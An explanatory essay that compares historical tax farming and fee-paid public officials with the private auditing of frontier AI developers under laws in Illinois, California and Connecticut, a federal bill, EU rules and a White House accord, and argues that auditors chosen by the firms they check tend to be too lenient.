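# What Tax Farming Teaches About Private Auditing of AI Safety

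## What was tax farming?

Tax farming was a system in which a ruler leased out the right to collect a tax. The leaseholder, a private person or company called a tax farmer, promised the treasury an agreed sum, collected the tax from the public and kept whatever remained. The name comes from an old sense of "farm" that meant a lease. Republican Rome, the Ottoman Empire, England and France all relied on the method at some time. Most governments now use direct collection, in which their own salaried officials collect taxes.

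Coşgel and Miceli (2007), in *Tax Collection in History*, note that some writers call every private tax collector a tax farmer, even one on a wage, while others reserve the term for collectors who pay the state a fixed sum. The narrower definition is more helpful because the fixed sum made a farmer's profit depend on how much he collected. Tax farmers were not always private citizens in the modern sense. Soldiers and palace servants often bid in the Ottoman auctions and sometimes dominated them.

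### How a lease worked

The state first defined the tax. In France, the farms mainly covered taxes on transactions, such as duties on salt, wine and goods crossing internal or external borders. Balla and Johnson (2009) point out in *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* that these taxes had clearly defined rates. Taxpayers could dispute a charge in the tax courts. At least in law, then, a farmer bought the right to collect an existing tax and could not create new ones.

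The ruler then had to set a price. Many rulers held an auction and took the best offer. According to a letter of 1576 to Lord Burghley, the chief minister of Elizabeth I of England, the queen was waiting to see the rival bids "to the end that she may choose the highest". Other rulers bargained with a single organised group of financiers, which is known as syndicate farming. *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France* (Johnson and Koyama, 2014) calls it cabal tax farming. Bargaining required more of the state because it needed its own estimate of what the tax was worth, from a survey or from the results of earlier auctions. In an auction, the bidders worked this out themselves and revealed it through their offers.

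The lease then fixed what the farmer would pay, which taxes he could collect and for how long. He seldom paid everything at once. Ottoman farmers usually put down part of the price and owed the rest in instalments, and guarantors pledged their property or their persons for the balance. Many farmers also made the ruler a loan, known as an "advance" or "anticipation", which the ruler repaid out of later tax receipts. In November 1667, for example, the English Treasury ordered a new lease of the excise, a duty that fell chiefly on beer and other drink, in Kent and four other counties. The farmers were to pay £54,780 a year for three years. They had already advanced three quarters' rent under the existing lease, and the Treasury kept that loan outstanding, to be repaid from the last half-year of the new lease.

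Tax farmers collected taxes with their own staff. In eighteenth-century France, they employed nearly 25,000 people in the provinces, some of them armed. Farmers kept the profit but still relied on the state's authority to make people pay. In August 1667, the farmers of the Kent excise complained that the brewers of Dover owed them a great deal of money, and that people in the town had wounded their officers while the magistrates did nothing. The Treasury ordered the magistrates to enforce the law.

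### A good year and a bad one

In a hypothetical example, a tax farmer takes a lease at 100. During the year he collects 130 and spends 15 on clerks, guards and offices. After paying the treasury its 100, he keeps a profit of 15.

With these takings and costs, the farmer could pay up to 115 for the lease before he lost money, but he only has to outbid his rivals. If his nearest rival would need to spend 30 to collect the same 130, that rival must stop bidding at 100, so the farmer wins at about that price. The auction in Johnson and Koyama's model works the same way, with the winner paying roughly what the runner-up thought the tax was worth. A third bidder with costs of 18 would push the price up to 112 and cut the winner's profit to 3. Competition moves money from the farmer to the treasury, and a farmer with no rivals can keep much more of it.

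If trade collapses and the same farmer collects only 90, he loses 25, because he still owes the treasury 100 and has still spent 15. On paper, the treasury still receives its 100.

Real leases did not always follow their terms so neatly. The farmers of the London excise had a similarly bad year because of the plague. Between November 1665 and December 1666 they took in £143,780, which was £13,700 less than their rent, according to Treasury records on British History Online. They had also spent £11,000 on management and collection, expected to lose £2,300 in bad debts, and claimed £684 over a duty on imported spirits. The king forgave them the whole £27,684. He did not grant the further £12,000 they felt they were due for risking their lives and for lending money at 6 per cent. In the terms of the invented example, the treasury bore the entire loss of 25 and the farmers broke even.

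Three men who farmed the excise of Westmorland, a poor northern county, did worse. They leased it in 1662 for three years at £900 a year, and they told the Treasury that they had topped up every year's rent from their own estates and lost £400. In July 1667 the Treasury saw no reason to let them off. But by October it had halted legal proceedings against them, because the excise commissioners had since reported that the rent was too high from the start.

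Such claims were easy to exaggerate. In August 1667 the Treasury told the commissioners to work out what each claimant had actually made from his farm, require him to prove his expenses on oath, and recommend nothing for a farmer who had not lost money. In a bad year, then, the state had to count receipts, which was work the lease was supposed to spare it.

Johnson and Koyama report that both England and France reduced farmers' payments after wars and other shocks, so the king rarely received a truly fixed amount. White (2004), in *From privatized to government‐administered tax collection*, nonetheless describes the farmers of eighteenth-century France as bearing the risk of fluctuating collections while earning high returns. Both accounts can be true if farmers bore the ordinary fluctuations and the ruler bore part of the losses from disasters. Coşgel and Miceli stress that under any contract,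 a farmer who lost enough might fail to pay.

### Principals, agents and who keeps the remainder

Economists describe these arrangements in terms of principals and agents. The principal, here the ruler, wants a job done, and the agent, here the collector, does it. They want different things, and the agent usually knows more about how hard he worked, what the merchants could have paid, and how much he pocketed. The residual claimant is whoever keeps what is left after fixed payments and costs. A tax farmer is both an agent and the residual claimant. He is also a principal, since he has to watch his own clerks, so a lease passes part of the ruler's problem on to him.

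Rulers could pay a collector in other ways. Coşgel and Miceli sort the historical contracts into fixed-rent contracts (tax farming), share contracts, and wage contracts. Under a share contract, the state and the collector split the actual takings at a ratio they agreed beforehand. This was the rarest form, though Prussia used it for the excise in its cities from the 1680s. Under a wage contract, the collector hands over everything and draws a salary, and the state normally sends supervisors to make sure he does the work.

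The table continues the invented example. Collections are 130 in the good year and 90 in the bad one, and costs are 15 in both. The collector on a share keeps a fifth of the collections and pays the costs himself. The state pays the collector on a wage a salary of 5 and covers the costs. The table omits the cost of supervisors.

| Contract | State, good year | State, bad year | Collector, good year | Collector, bad year |
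|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rent (tax farming) | 100 | 100 | 15 | −25 |
| Share of receipts | 104 | 72 | 11 | 3 |
| Wage | 110 | 70 | 5 | 5 |

Takings fall by 40 between the two years. The tax farmer bears the whole loss himself, while under the wage contract the state bears it. Under the share contract, the state loses 32 and the collector loses 8.

The more of the revenue risk collectors bear, the more they gain by collecting more. If working harder brings in an extra 10, a tax farmer keeps all 10, a collector on a one-fifth share keeps 2, and a salaried official gets nothing. They would keep the same amounts if the extra 10 were money a merchant never owed, so the incentive that made tax farmers diligent could also lead them to overcharge.

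Each contract also requires the state to measure something different. A share contract depends on an accurate count of the takings, a wage on good supervision, and a fixed rent on someone's estimate of what the tax should yield. Coşgel and Miceli explain rulers' choices among these contracts by the cost of the measurements.

### From Rome to the French Revolution

By the third century BC, the Roman Republic was auctioning tax contracts to businessmen called publicani. Malmendier (2009), in *Law and Finance “at the Origin”*, explains that the Republic never built a large bureaucracy and instead contracted out almost everything, from supplying the army to feeding the geese on the Capitol. The censors, the magistrates who kept the register of citizens, held most of the auctions in the Forum. The law required them to let tax contracts in public, to prevent secret deals with favourites. A contract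 normally ran for five years and might cover port duties, a tenth of the harvest or the fee for grazing on public land. The emperors did build a bureaucracy. Augustus began to transfer the provincial taxes to his own officials, and by the reign of Trajan (98–117 AD) the publicani collected only a few taxes, such as the inheritance tax. Gutiérrez and Martínez‑Esteller (2022), in *Tax collection in the Roman Empire*, describe the change as a move to a more centralised administration based on the census.

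The Abbasid caliphs also auctioned tax contracts, and later Islamic states followed them. In the sixteenth-century Ottoman Empire, two thirds or more of revenue at first came through grants that let cavalrymen collect taxes in place of a salary. Tax farming, which brought in the cash, supplied about a fifth of revenue in Anatolia in 1527–28, a quarter in the European provinces and four fifths in Egypt. Small partnerships, typically of two to four people, held leases of one to three years, but could lose a lease early if they didn't match a better bid. In 1618, four partnerships in turn held the salt works of Salonica. From 1695 the sultans sold leases for life. They revoked these in 1793, and a restricted form returned between 1808 and 1840.

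England adopted tax farming late and abandoned it early. Its medieval kings had occasionally leased out the customs, but regular competitive farming began in 1568. In 1604 the Crown merged the main customs duties into one Great Farm and let it, initially for £112,400 a year, to a syndicate whose members also lent the king money. Parliament seized the farm in 1641, shortly before the Civil War, and refused to honour the king's debts to the farmers. The restored monarchy brought customs farming back in 1662. Talks over a new lease broke down in 1671, according to SNAC's *Commissioners of His Majesty's Customs* (2016), a short archival history, and the Crown replaced the farm with a Board of Customs. In 1683 the Crown also took over collection of the excise from private farmers.

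French kings leased out their tax farms parish by parish until the early sixteenth century, then merged them in stages. The salt taxes came under one group of farmers between 1578 and 1598, the main customs duties in 1598 and the sales taxes in 1604. In 1681 a single syndicate, the Company of General Farms, took over all of them. It held them until the Revolution, apart from an interruption around 1720, and from 1726 its forty partners worked under a single lease, renewable every six years. Johnson and Koyama cite an estimate that tax farms supplied 45 per cent of the Crown's ordinary revenue between 1662 and 1773, which they regard as an upper bound. The revolutionaries abolished the company in 1790 and guillotined 28 of the farmers in 1794, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier.

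### Why AI auditing invites the comparison

Governments are now writing laws under which private firms check the safety claims and practices of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The developer usually pays the firm's fee. Checking a dangerous technology is a public task, as collecting a tax is. In both cases, a state that lacks the staff and knowledge to do the task lets private parties do it for profit, and then has to judge work that it could not easily have done itself. The likeness is partial, because an AI auditor is paid a fee and has no claim to a surplus of tax. It is also an inference drawn from two separate literatures. But any government that relies on private auditors will recognise the ruler's difficulty with the tax farmer, who knew more than the ruler did and had his own income to think of.

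## Who audits frontier AI developers today, and who pays?

Outside bodies already test frontier AI models, mostly by agreement with the developers. No American law now in force requires yearly safety audits of frontier developers. Illinois will be the first state to require them, from January 2028. California has passed two laws about AI auditors, a bill is before Congress, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Under almost all these arrangements, the developer chooses and pays the body that checks it.

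### Four kinds of outside check

People use the word "audit" loosely for several different services. Suppose a developer promises in writing to test every new model's knowledge of biological weapons before release, and to block dangerous questions with a filter. In a model evaluation, outside testers would give the model biology problems to measure how much it could help someone build a weapon. In red-teaming, they would try to get forbidden answers past the filter. A third-party auditor would read the company's records and interview its staff to find out whether it ran the promised test before release and acted on the result. Certification is a formal statement by an approved body that the developer or the model meets a standard, and it can rest on any of the other three.

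A developer with weak written promises could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model. A good evaluation result applies to one model at one time, so it is weak evidence of how the company will treat the next one.

Evaluations are also hard to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and finds little agreement about which risks matter most. These problems also affect audits that rely on a developer's test results.

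### Who does the checking

METR, a non-profit in California, is among the best-known evaluators. It measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape human control. Donors fund it, and it has said that it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they gave it free model access and computing credits. The developer still decided what METR could see. For its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained the model. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. Apollo Research, a British group that tests models for deception, had less access when it examined OpenAI's o1 in 2024, because it could not read the model's raw reasoning.

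Commercial firms sell similar work. Irregular, a security company that tests models' hacking abilities, has leading AI developers as customers and raised $80 million from investors in 2025. Unlike METR, it depends on developers for income.

Governments run their own testing bodies with taxpayers' money. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce. Under its earlier name, the American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. These agreements were voluntary, as was the access developers gave the British institute.

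None of these bodies started out auditing company records. Accountants already do that work, and California's lawmakers evidently expect them to enter the market, since the legislature wrote special rules for accounting firms that audit AI.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in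 a single incident.

From 2028, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's framework provisions. The audit therefore depends heavily on the contents of the framework, which the developer writes. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires a framework to cover ten subjects, such as the security of unreleased models and the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, which the developer sets. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls.

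The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide to the final act by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists the main restrictions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, the payment may not depend on the audit's results, and the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. The audit clause creates no licence or register, so no official approves an auditor before it starts work.

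The auditor is entitled to see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may impose security rules. In the Senate's version, these could include requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and restricting the notes it takes.

The state receives less information than the auditor. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that, under the final act, the developer makes whatever redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It then sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and publishes it with a summary on its website. The developer must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, but no state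 body has an explicit right to read it.

If an auditor found that a developer had released a model before finishing a promised security test, the report would have to describe the lapse. The developer could redact the details of the security weakness but would have to give a reason. The attorney general would know that something had gone wrong but might be unable to tell how serious it was. In 1667 the English Treasury could make a tax farmer prove his expenses on oath before it accepted his claimed losses, but an Illinois official who doubted a redaction would have to seek the full report by another legal route, such as an investigation.

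A bad audit does not by itself stop a developer from releasing a model, but it could lead to a penalty for breaking the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley, another law firm, warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. That risk may influence developers more than the fines, which a company with several billion dollars in revenue could easily afford.

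### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Several other schemes use independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to verify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the scholar Gillian Hadfield, who proposed "regulatory markets" in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a related version, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. Supporters reason that legislators understand frontier AI less well than laboratories do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should keep their standards current. LawAI objects that the verifiers' customers would be the companies they judge.

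Fathom backed California's SB 813, which changed a great deal in the legislature. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone who then sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. That protection would have made certification worth a lot of money to developers.

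The legislature passed the bill without the presumption that served as its liability shield, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. LawAI's essay describes the version with the shield and reports that it failed. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the court that it passed such an audit, but the court can still find that the developer was careless.

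The law also states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, poor records, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. An IVO may charge the companies it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the fee cannot depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence. It does not have to disclose what it found at any particular company.

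The agency must also consult working groups on the standards, and these groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The companies that IVOs will assess can therefore help shape the tests, though safety experts will also be consulted.

Newsom signed a second law, AB 1405, on the same day (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). It sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits, which assess the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

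To join the register, an auditor pays a fee and supplies information about its services, standards and methods. Registration is not an endorsement by the state. The rules for audits themselves are stricter. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which reproduces the law and its drafts, a registered auditor may not assess systems that it designed or ran for the client. It also may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the matter under audit. During an audit, the people working on it may not seek or accept a job with the client. An earlier draft would have also barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final law dropped that restriction.

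Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it passes the case to the state's Board of Accountancy. It can investigate other auditors itself, strike them off the register and refer them to the attorney general. Members of the public can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so.

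The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including any important gaps in the auditor's access.

The two California laws regulate a service that the state does not yet require frontier developers to buy. Cooley points out that neither California's main frontier AI law nor New York's requires an independent audit. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit." She sees the new laws as groundwork for later requirements.

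### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The most detailed scheme is the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in July 2026. It was not yet law in early December. If the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two separate checks. The first is a yearly compliance audit, worded almost identically to the one in the Illinois law. It would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would choose and pay their own auditors, with the same bans on shared financial interests and payment by results. The audit clause would let federal officials see a redacted report,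 as in Illinois, but the bill's general rule on redactions would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact for publication.

The second check would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. Unlike a compliance auditor, which could approve a company that faithfully followed a poor framework, an IVO would have to report that the framework was poor. Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill gives no method for weighing the two. Much would therefore depend on the IVO's judgment and on regulations the Commerce Department has yet to write.

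The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to set out its tests and methods, disclose its sources of funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry. The developer would still choose among the licensed IVOs, and LawAI expects the developer to pay the one it chose.

At least once every six months, the IVO would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those plans were adequate. By the thirtieth day, the developer would have to send the government its response with that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

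Officials could ask for the full report and supporting materials at any time, and could challenge a redaction they thought too broad. They could also order extra assessments, for instance after a serious incident. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to tell them.

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development or use. The IVO would have no power to stop a release. Developers that broke the rules on assessments, such as by refusing access, could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

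The bill would also give an IVO a reason to point out problems. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The threat works only if somebody discovers the failure, and catastrophes are rare enough that a careless IVO might go unnoticed for years.

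The bill would protect a licensed IVO from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that missed a danger through ordinary carelessness could therefore lose its licence without owing the victims anything. Without that protection, perhaps few firms would accept the work, because one catastrophe could bankrupt them.

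The drafters were evidently unsure whether a healthy market would develop, since they would require Congress's audit office to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity, and any threats to their independence from the AI industry.

### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut enacted its own scheme in the spring of 2026, as part of a wider AI law. LawAI reports that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs under a pilot lasting several years. A certificate from one of them would give a company an advantage in court, but not full protection from liability. Connecticut has kept some of the legal reward that California removed. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether an IVO system would work.

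### Europe's external evaluations

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could matter a good deal while there are so few evaluators.

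OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but a signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer normally appoints the outside evaluators. Their findings go into a report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and the public gets a summary where one is needed. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. None of the American schemes gives a public authority the power to choose the examiner.

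### The White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

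The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

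The companies have thus agreed to hire their auditors a month before the standards for those controls are due. An auditor could use that month to prepare. It might instead help write the standards and later judge its own work, which AB 1405 will forbid for covered audits in California. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

### The schemes compared

The table separates the two checks in the FRONTIER Act because they differ in who oversees the auditor and in the possible consequences of a bad report.

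| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who oversees the auditor | What is published | What the audit changes for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Developer | Developer | No licensing body | Summary and redacted report | Possible evidence for penalties; no direct bar on release |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer, at market rates | Government Operations Agency | IVO's methods and funding changes, not its findings | Relevant in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
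| California AB 1405 (register from 2029) | Client | Client | Government Operations Agency; Board of Accountancy for accountants | Auditor's registration details, not its report | Nothing directly |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | Developer | Developer | No licensing body | Summary and redacted report | Possible evidence for penalties |
| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (bill) | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Developer | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Summary and redacted report | Must respond to recommendations; an imminent risk can lead to a suspension order |
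| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, from up to five IVOs | Typically the developer | Consumer-protection department | Unclear | Some help in court |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer; the Commission can appoint its own experts | Normally the developer | No licensing body; the AI Office supervises the developer | Summary where needed | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Company | Company | Unclear | Unclear | No legal effect |

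## How close is the comparison?

Under nearly all the AI schemes, the developer can choose its auditor, whereas a merchant in eighteenth-century France could not choose his tax collector. Some of the best evidence on why this matters comes from the United States, where officials were paid by the task for much of the nineteenth century. Parrillo's (2014) *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* summarises his book on how these payments worked and why legislators replaced them with salaries.

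### Fees from customers and bounties on offenders

Parrillo divides the payments into two kinds. A facilitative payment came from someone who wanted something from an official, such as citizenship or a plot of public land. A bounty rewarded an official for doing something to a person who did not want it done. Prosecutors, for example, received a fee for each conviction, and tax collectors received a percentage of the evaded taxes they uncovered. A facilitative payment made the applicant a customer, so the official tended to grant the request, while a bounty gave him a reason to act against the person he was dealing with.

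The clerks who handled citizenship applications show how much the first kind of payment could influence a decision. In the New York state courts of the 1840s, a clerk earned $2.50 only if a naturalisation application succeeded. The clerks had a good deal of discretion and used it generously in applicants' favour. *Money Matters* (Collins, 2014) describes how, before elections, party officials rounded up immigrants, paid their fees in exchange for their votes, and came to court with stacks of five-dollar bills, handing the clerk one for every two approvals.

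Land officers behaved in much the same way. The Graduation Act of 1854 cut the price of public land for people who meant to settle and farm it. But the local officers lived partly on fees, and *History of Public Land Law Development* explains that a large purchase earned them more for their time than many small ones. The officer in Grand Rapids, Michigan, had no objection to speculators as long as they swore the required oath to settle, which he said was not binding. Men trying to buy as little as 40 acres complained that the officers served buyers with a lot of money first.

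Facilitative payments made officials quick and helpful, and an applicant could pay a little extra for faster service. Legislators turned against them in two stages. Between about 1775 and 1850, they increasingly fixed the fees by law, because an official with a monopoly could overcharge and because officials who lived on fees could carry on without money from the legislature. The lists of fees could not keep up with new kinds of business, so officials and applicants kept striking private bargains, which were now illegal. Legislators eventually found it simpler to ban the fees and pay salaries.

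The second stage came around 1900, when people who disliked the officials' generosity organised. Nativists wanted fewer immigrants to become citizens, and conservationists wanted to stop giving away public land. Ariens (2014), reviewing Parrillo's *Against the Profit Motive*, stresses that people had come to see land as limited, so that a plot granted to one person was lost to everyone else. Naturalization was also disorganised. In 1905 a commission counted more than five thousand courts that could grant citizenship, with no central supervision, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *Emigrants Coming to the “Land of Promise”*. The Naturalization Act of 1906 introduced full-time salaried examiners.

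The examiners had about as much discretion as the clerks and used it to refuse people. Collins quotes Parrillo's conclusion that naturalisation became "harder and less friendly to immigrants, not that it became more accurate". The change to salaries made officials more likely to refuse applicants, but there is no sign that it made them better at judging who qualified.

Bounties ended for a different reason. From the middle of the nineteenth century, legislators passed more laws that many communities disliked, such as permanent federal excises and bans on alcohol. Part-time local officers would not enforce these laws against their neighbours, so legislators offered bounties to people who would. The bounties produced plenty of enforcement, but communities resisted the laws as much as before, and possibly more. An essay in Boston Review quotes complaints in Congress in the 1890s about "frivolous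 and unnecessary" prosecutions and the harassment of poor men for trivial offences. Police in Birmingham, Alabama, whose pay depended partly on the number of arrests they made, arrested so many black workers that others began leaving the area. According to a review from the Cato Institute, local employers then successfully pressed for an end to the arrest fees.

Parrillo argues that legislators chose salaries for law enforcers because people more readily obey an official who has nothing to gain from punishing them. The Cato Institute's reviewer is more skeptical of salaries, noting that prosecutors who no longer earn a fee per conviction still pursue famous cases to win higher office.

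### Which way would an AI auditor err?

Tax farming belongs in the same category as bounties, although nobody paid the farmer for each case. He kept whatever he overcharged, and if he let a merchant off, he lost the money himself.

An AI auditor hired by a developer has nearly the opposite incentive. It gains nothing by exaggerating a danger, and a severe report may lose it the next contract, with this developer or another, so it is tempted to find too little. The usual image of tax farming, a greedy collector squeezing the public, therefore predicts the wrong error for most AI audits, and the New York clerk with his $2.50 is a better guide.

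The clerk differed from the auditor in one important way. His fee depended on his saying yes, while Illinois, California and the FRONTIER Act forbid fees that depend on the result. But the doctors who examined Civil War veterans for pensions worked under a similar rule. The government paid a private doctor for each veteran he examined, and veterans soon learned to avoid the strict doctors, so a doctor who wanted patients had to be known for generosity. By the 1890s pensions made up nearly half of federal spending, and the government regained control only after it put the examining doctors on salary.

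The pension case suggests that banning payment by results leaves much of the problem in place, and that an AI auditor might be lenient even if the government paid its fee, provided the developer could still choose the auditor. Similarly, *Government is Special* (Michaels 2014) argues that government contractors tend to go along with the officials they work for because they lack a civil servant's job security. In an AI audit, the developer, rather than an official, can replace the auditor.

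Another worry is that auditors could favor their largest clients, as officers at the land offices gave the best service to the biggest buyers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and each could be a large part of an auditor's business.

This argument rests on incentives and one country's history. It doesn't show how often paid inspectors give in to those incentives, which experiments on paid auditors have measured more directly. Parrillo himself sees a limit to such analogies, because nearly all the officials he studied had sworn an oath and belonged to the government. Private firms have looser ties to the state, their greed does less damage to its reputation, and they usually lack its powers to investigate and punish.

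The table sets out the comparison for the commonest arrangement, an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

| | Tax farmer | AI auditor hired by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Why the state uses a private party | Too few staff, too little knowledge of what the tax could yield | Too few staff, too little knowledge of the models |
| What the private party knows better than the state | Takings and costs | How thorough the audit was |
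| Who chooses it | The ruler | The developer |
| How it earns more | Collecting more from taxpayers | Winning more work from developers |
| Power over those it deals with | Can call on the state to force payment | Can write a critical report |
| Likely error | Takes too much | Finds too little |
| Who suffers from the error | The taxpayer | The public |

### Errors that nobody sees

A treasury could count the rent to check that the tax farmer had paid in full, though it knew much less about how the farmer had treated the taxpayers. A government that receives a favourable audit report has no such figure to check, because a careless auditor and a careful one can write the same report about the same company.

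Even a decade without a catastrophe could be weak evidence that an auditor is rigorous. Suppose that lax auditing leaves a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is still about 90 per cent. Smaller failures would be more informative. A former employee might reveal that the company had skipped a test, or a model might do some lesser harm that the audit should have anticipated. A government that wanted to judge its auditors would have to collect such cases deliberately.

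Taxpayers also did some of the state's checking. A merchant whose tax farmer charged him 12 instead of 10 knew he had lost 2, and in France he could take the matter to a tax court. Nobody outside an AI company notices a lax audit in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes an industry of private auditors whose "deep, secure access to non-public information" would let them give outsiders justified confidence in a developer's claims. But outsiders who can't see that information can't easily tell a good audit from a bad one.

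A developer that finds its auditor too strict can afford lobbyists, so legislators are likely to hear far more about harsh audits than about lenient ones. Fee-paid clerks and land officers stayed in business for decades for a similar reason. Their customers were content, and in Parrillo's account the arrangement lasted until other groups organised against it. Groups that campaign for AI safety already exist, so the public is better represented than it was in the land offices of 1854. But under most of the schemes, these groups would see only a summary or a redacted report.

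The errors also differ in whether they can be corrected. A court could order a tax farmer to return an overcharge with interest, but no payment could undo the release of a weapon that killed thousands of people. This is a reason to prefer auditors who are somewhat too strict, although strictness can delay useful and harmless systems.

### The AI arrangements closest to tax farming

No published work appears to compare tax farming with AI safety auditing. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, draws lessons for AI from nine existing audit regimes in high-risk industries. The closest work that does discuss tax farming is an essay on financial regulation, Schneier and Sanders's *AI and the SEC Whistleblower Program* (2024). It describes the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program as a modern form of tax farming. The Commission, which regulates the American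 stock market, pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the large penalties that result from their tips.

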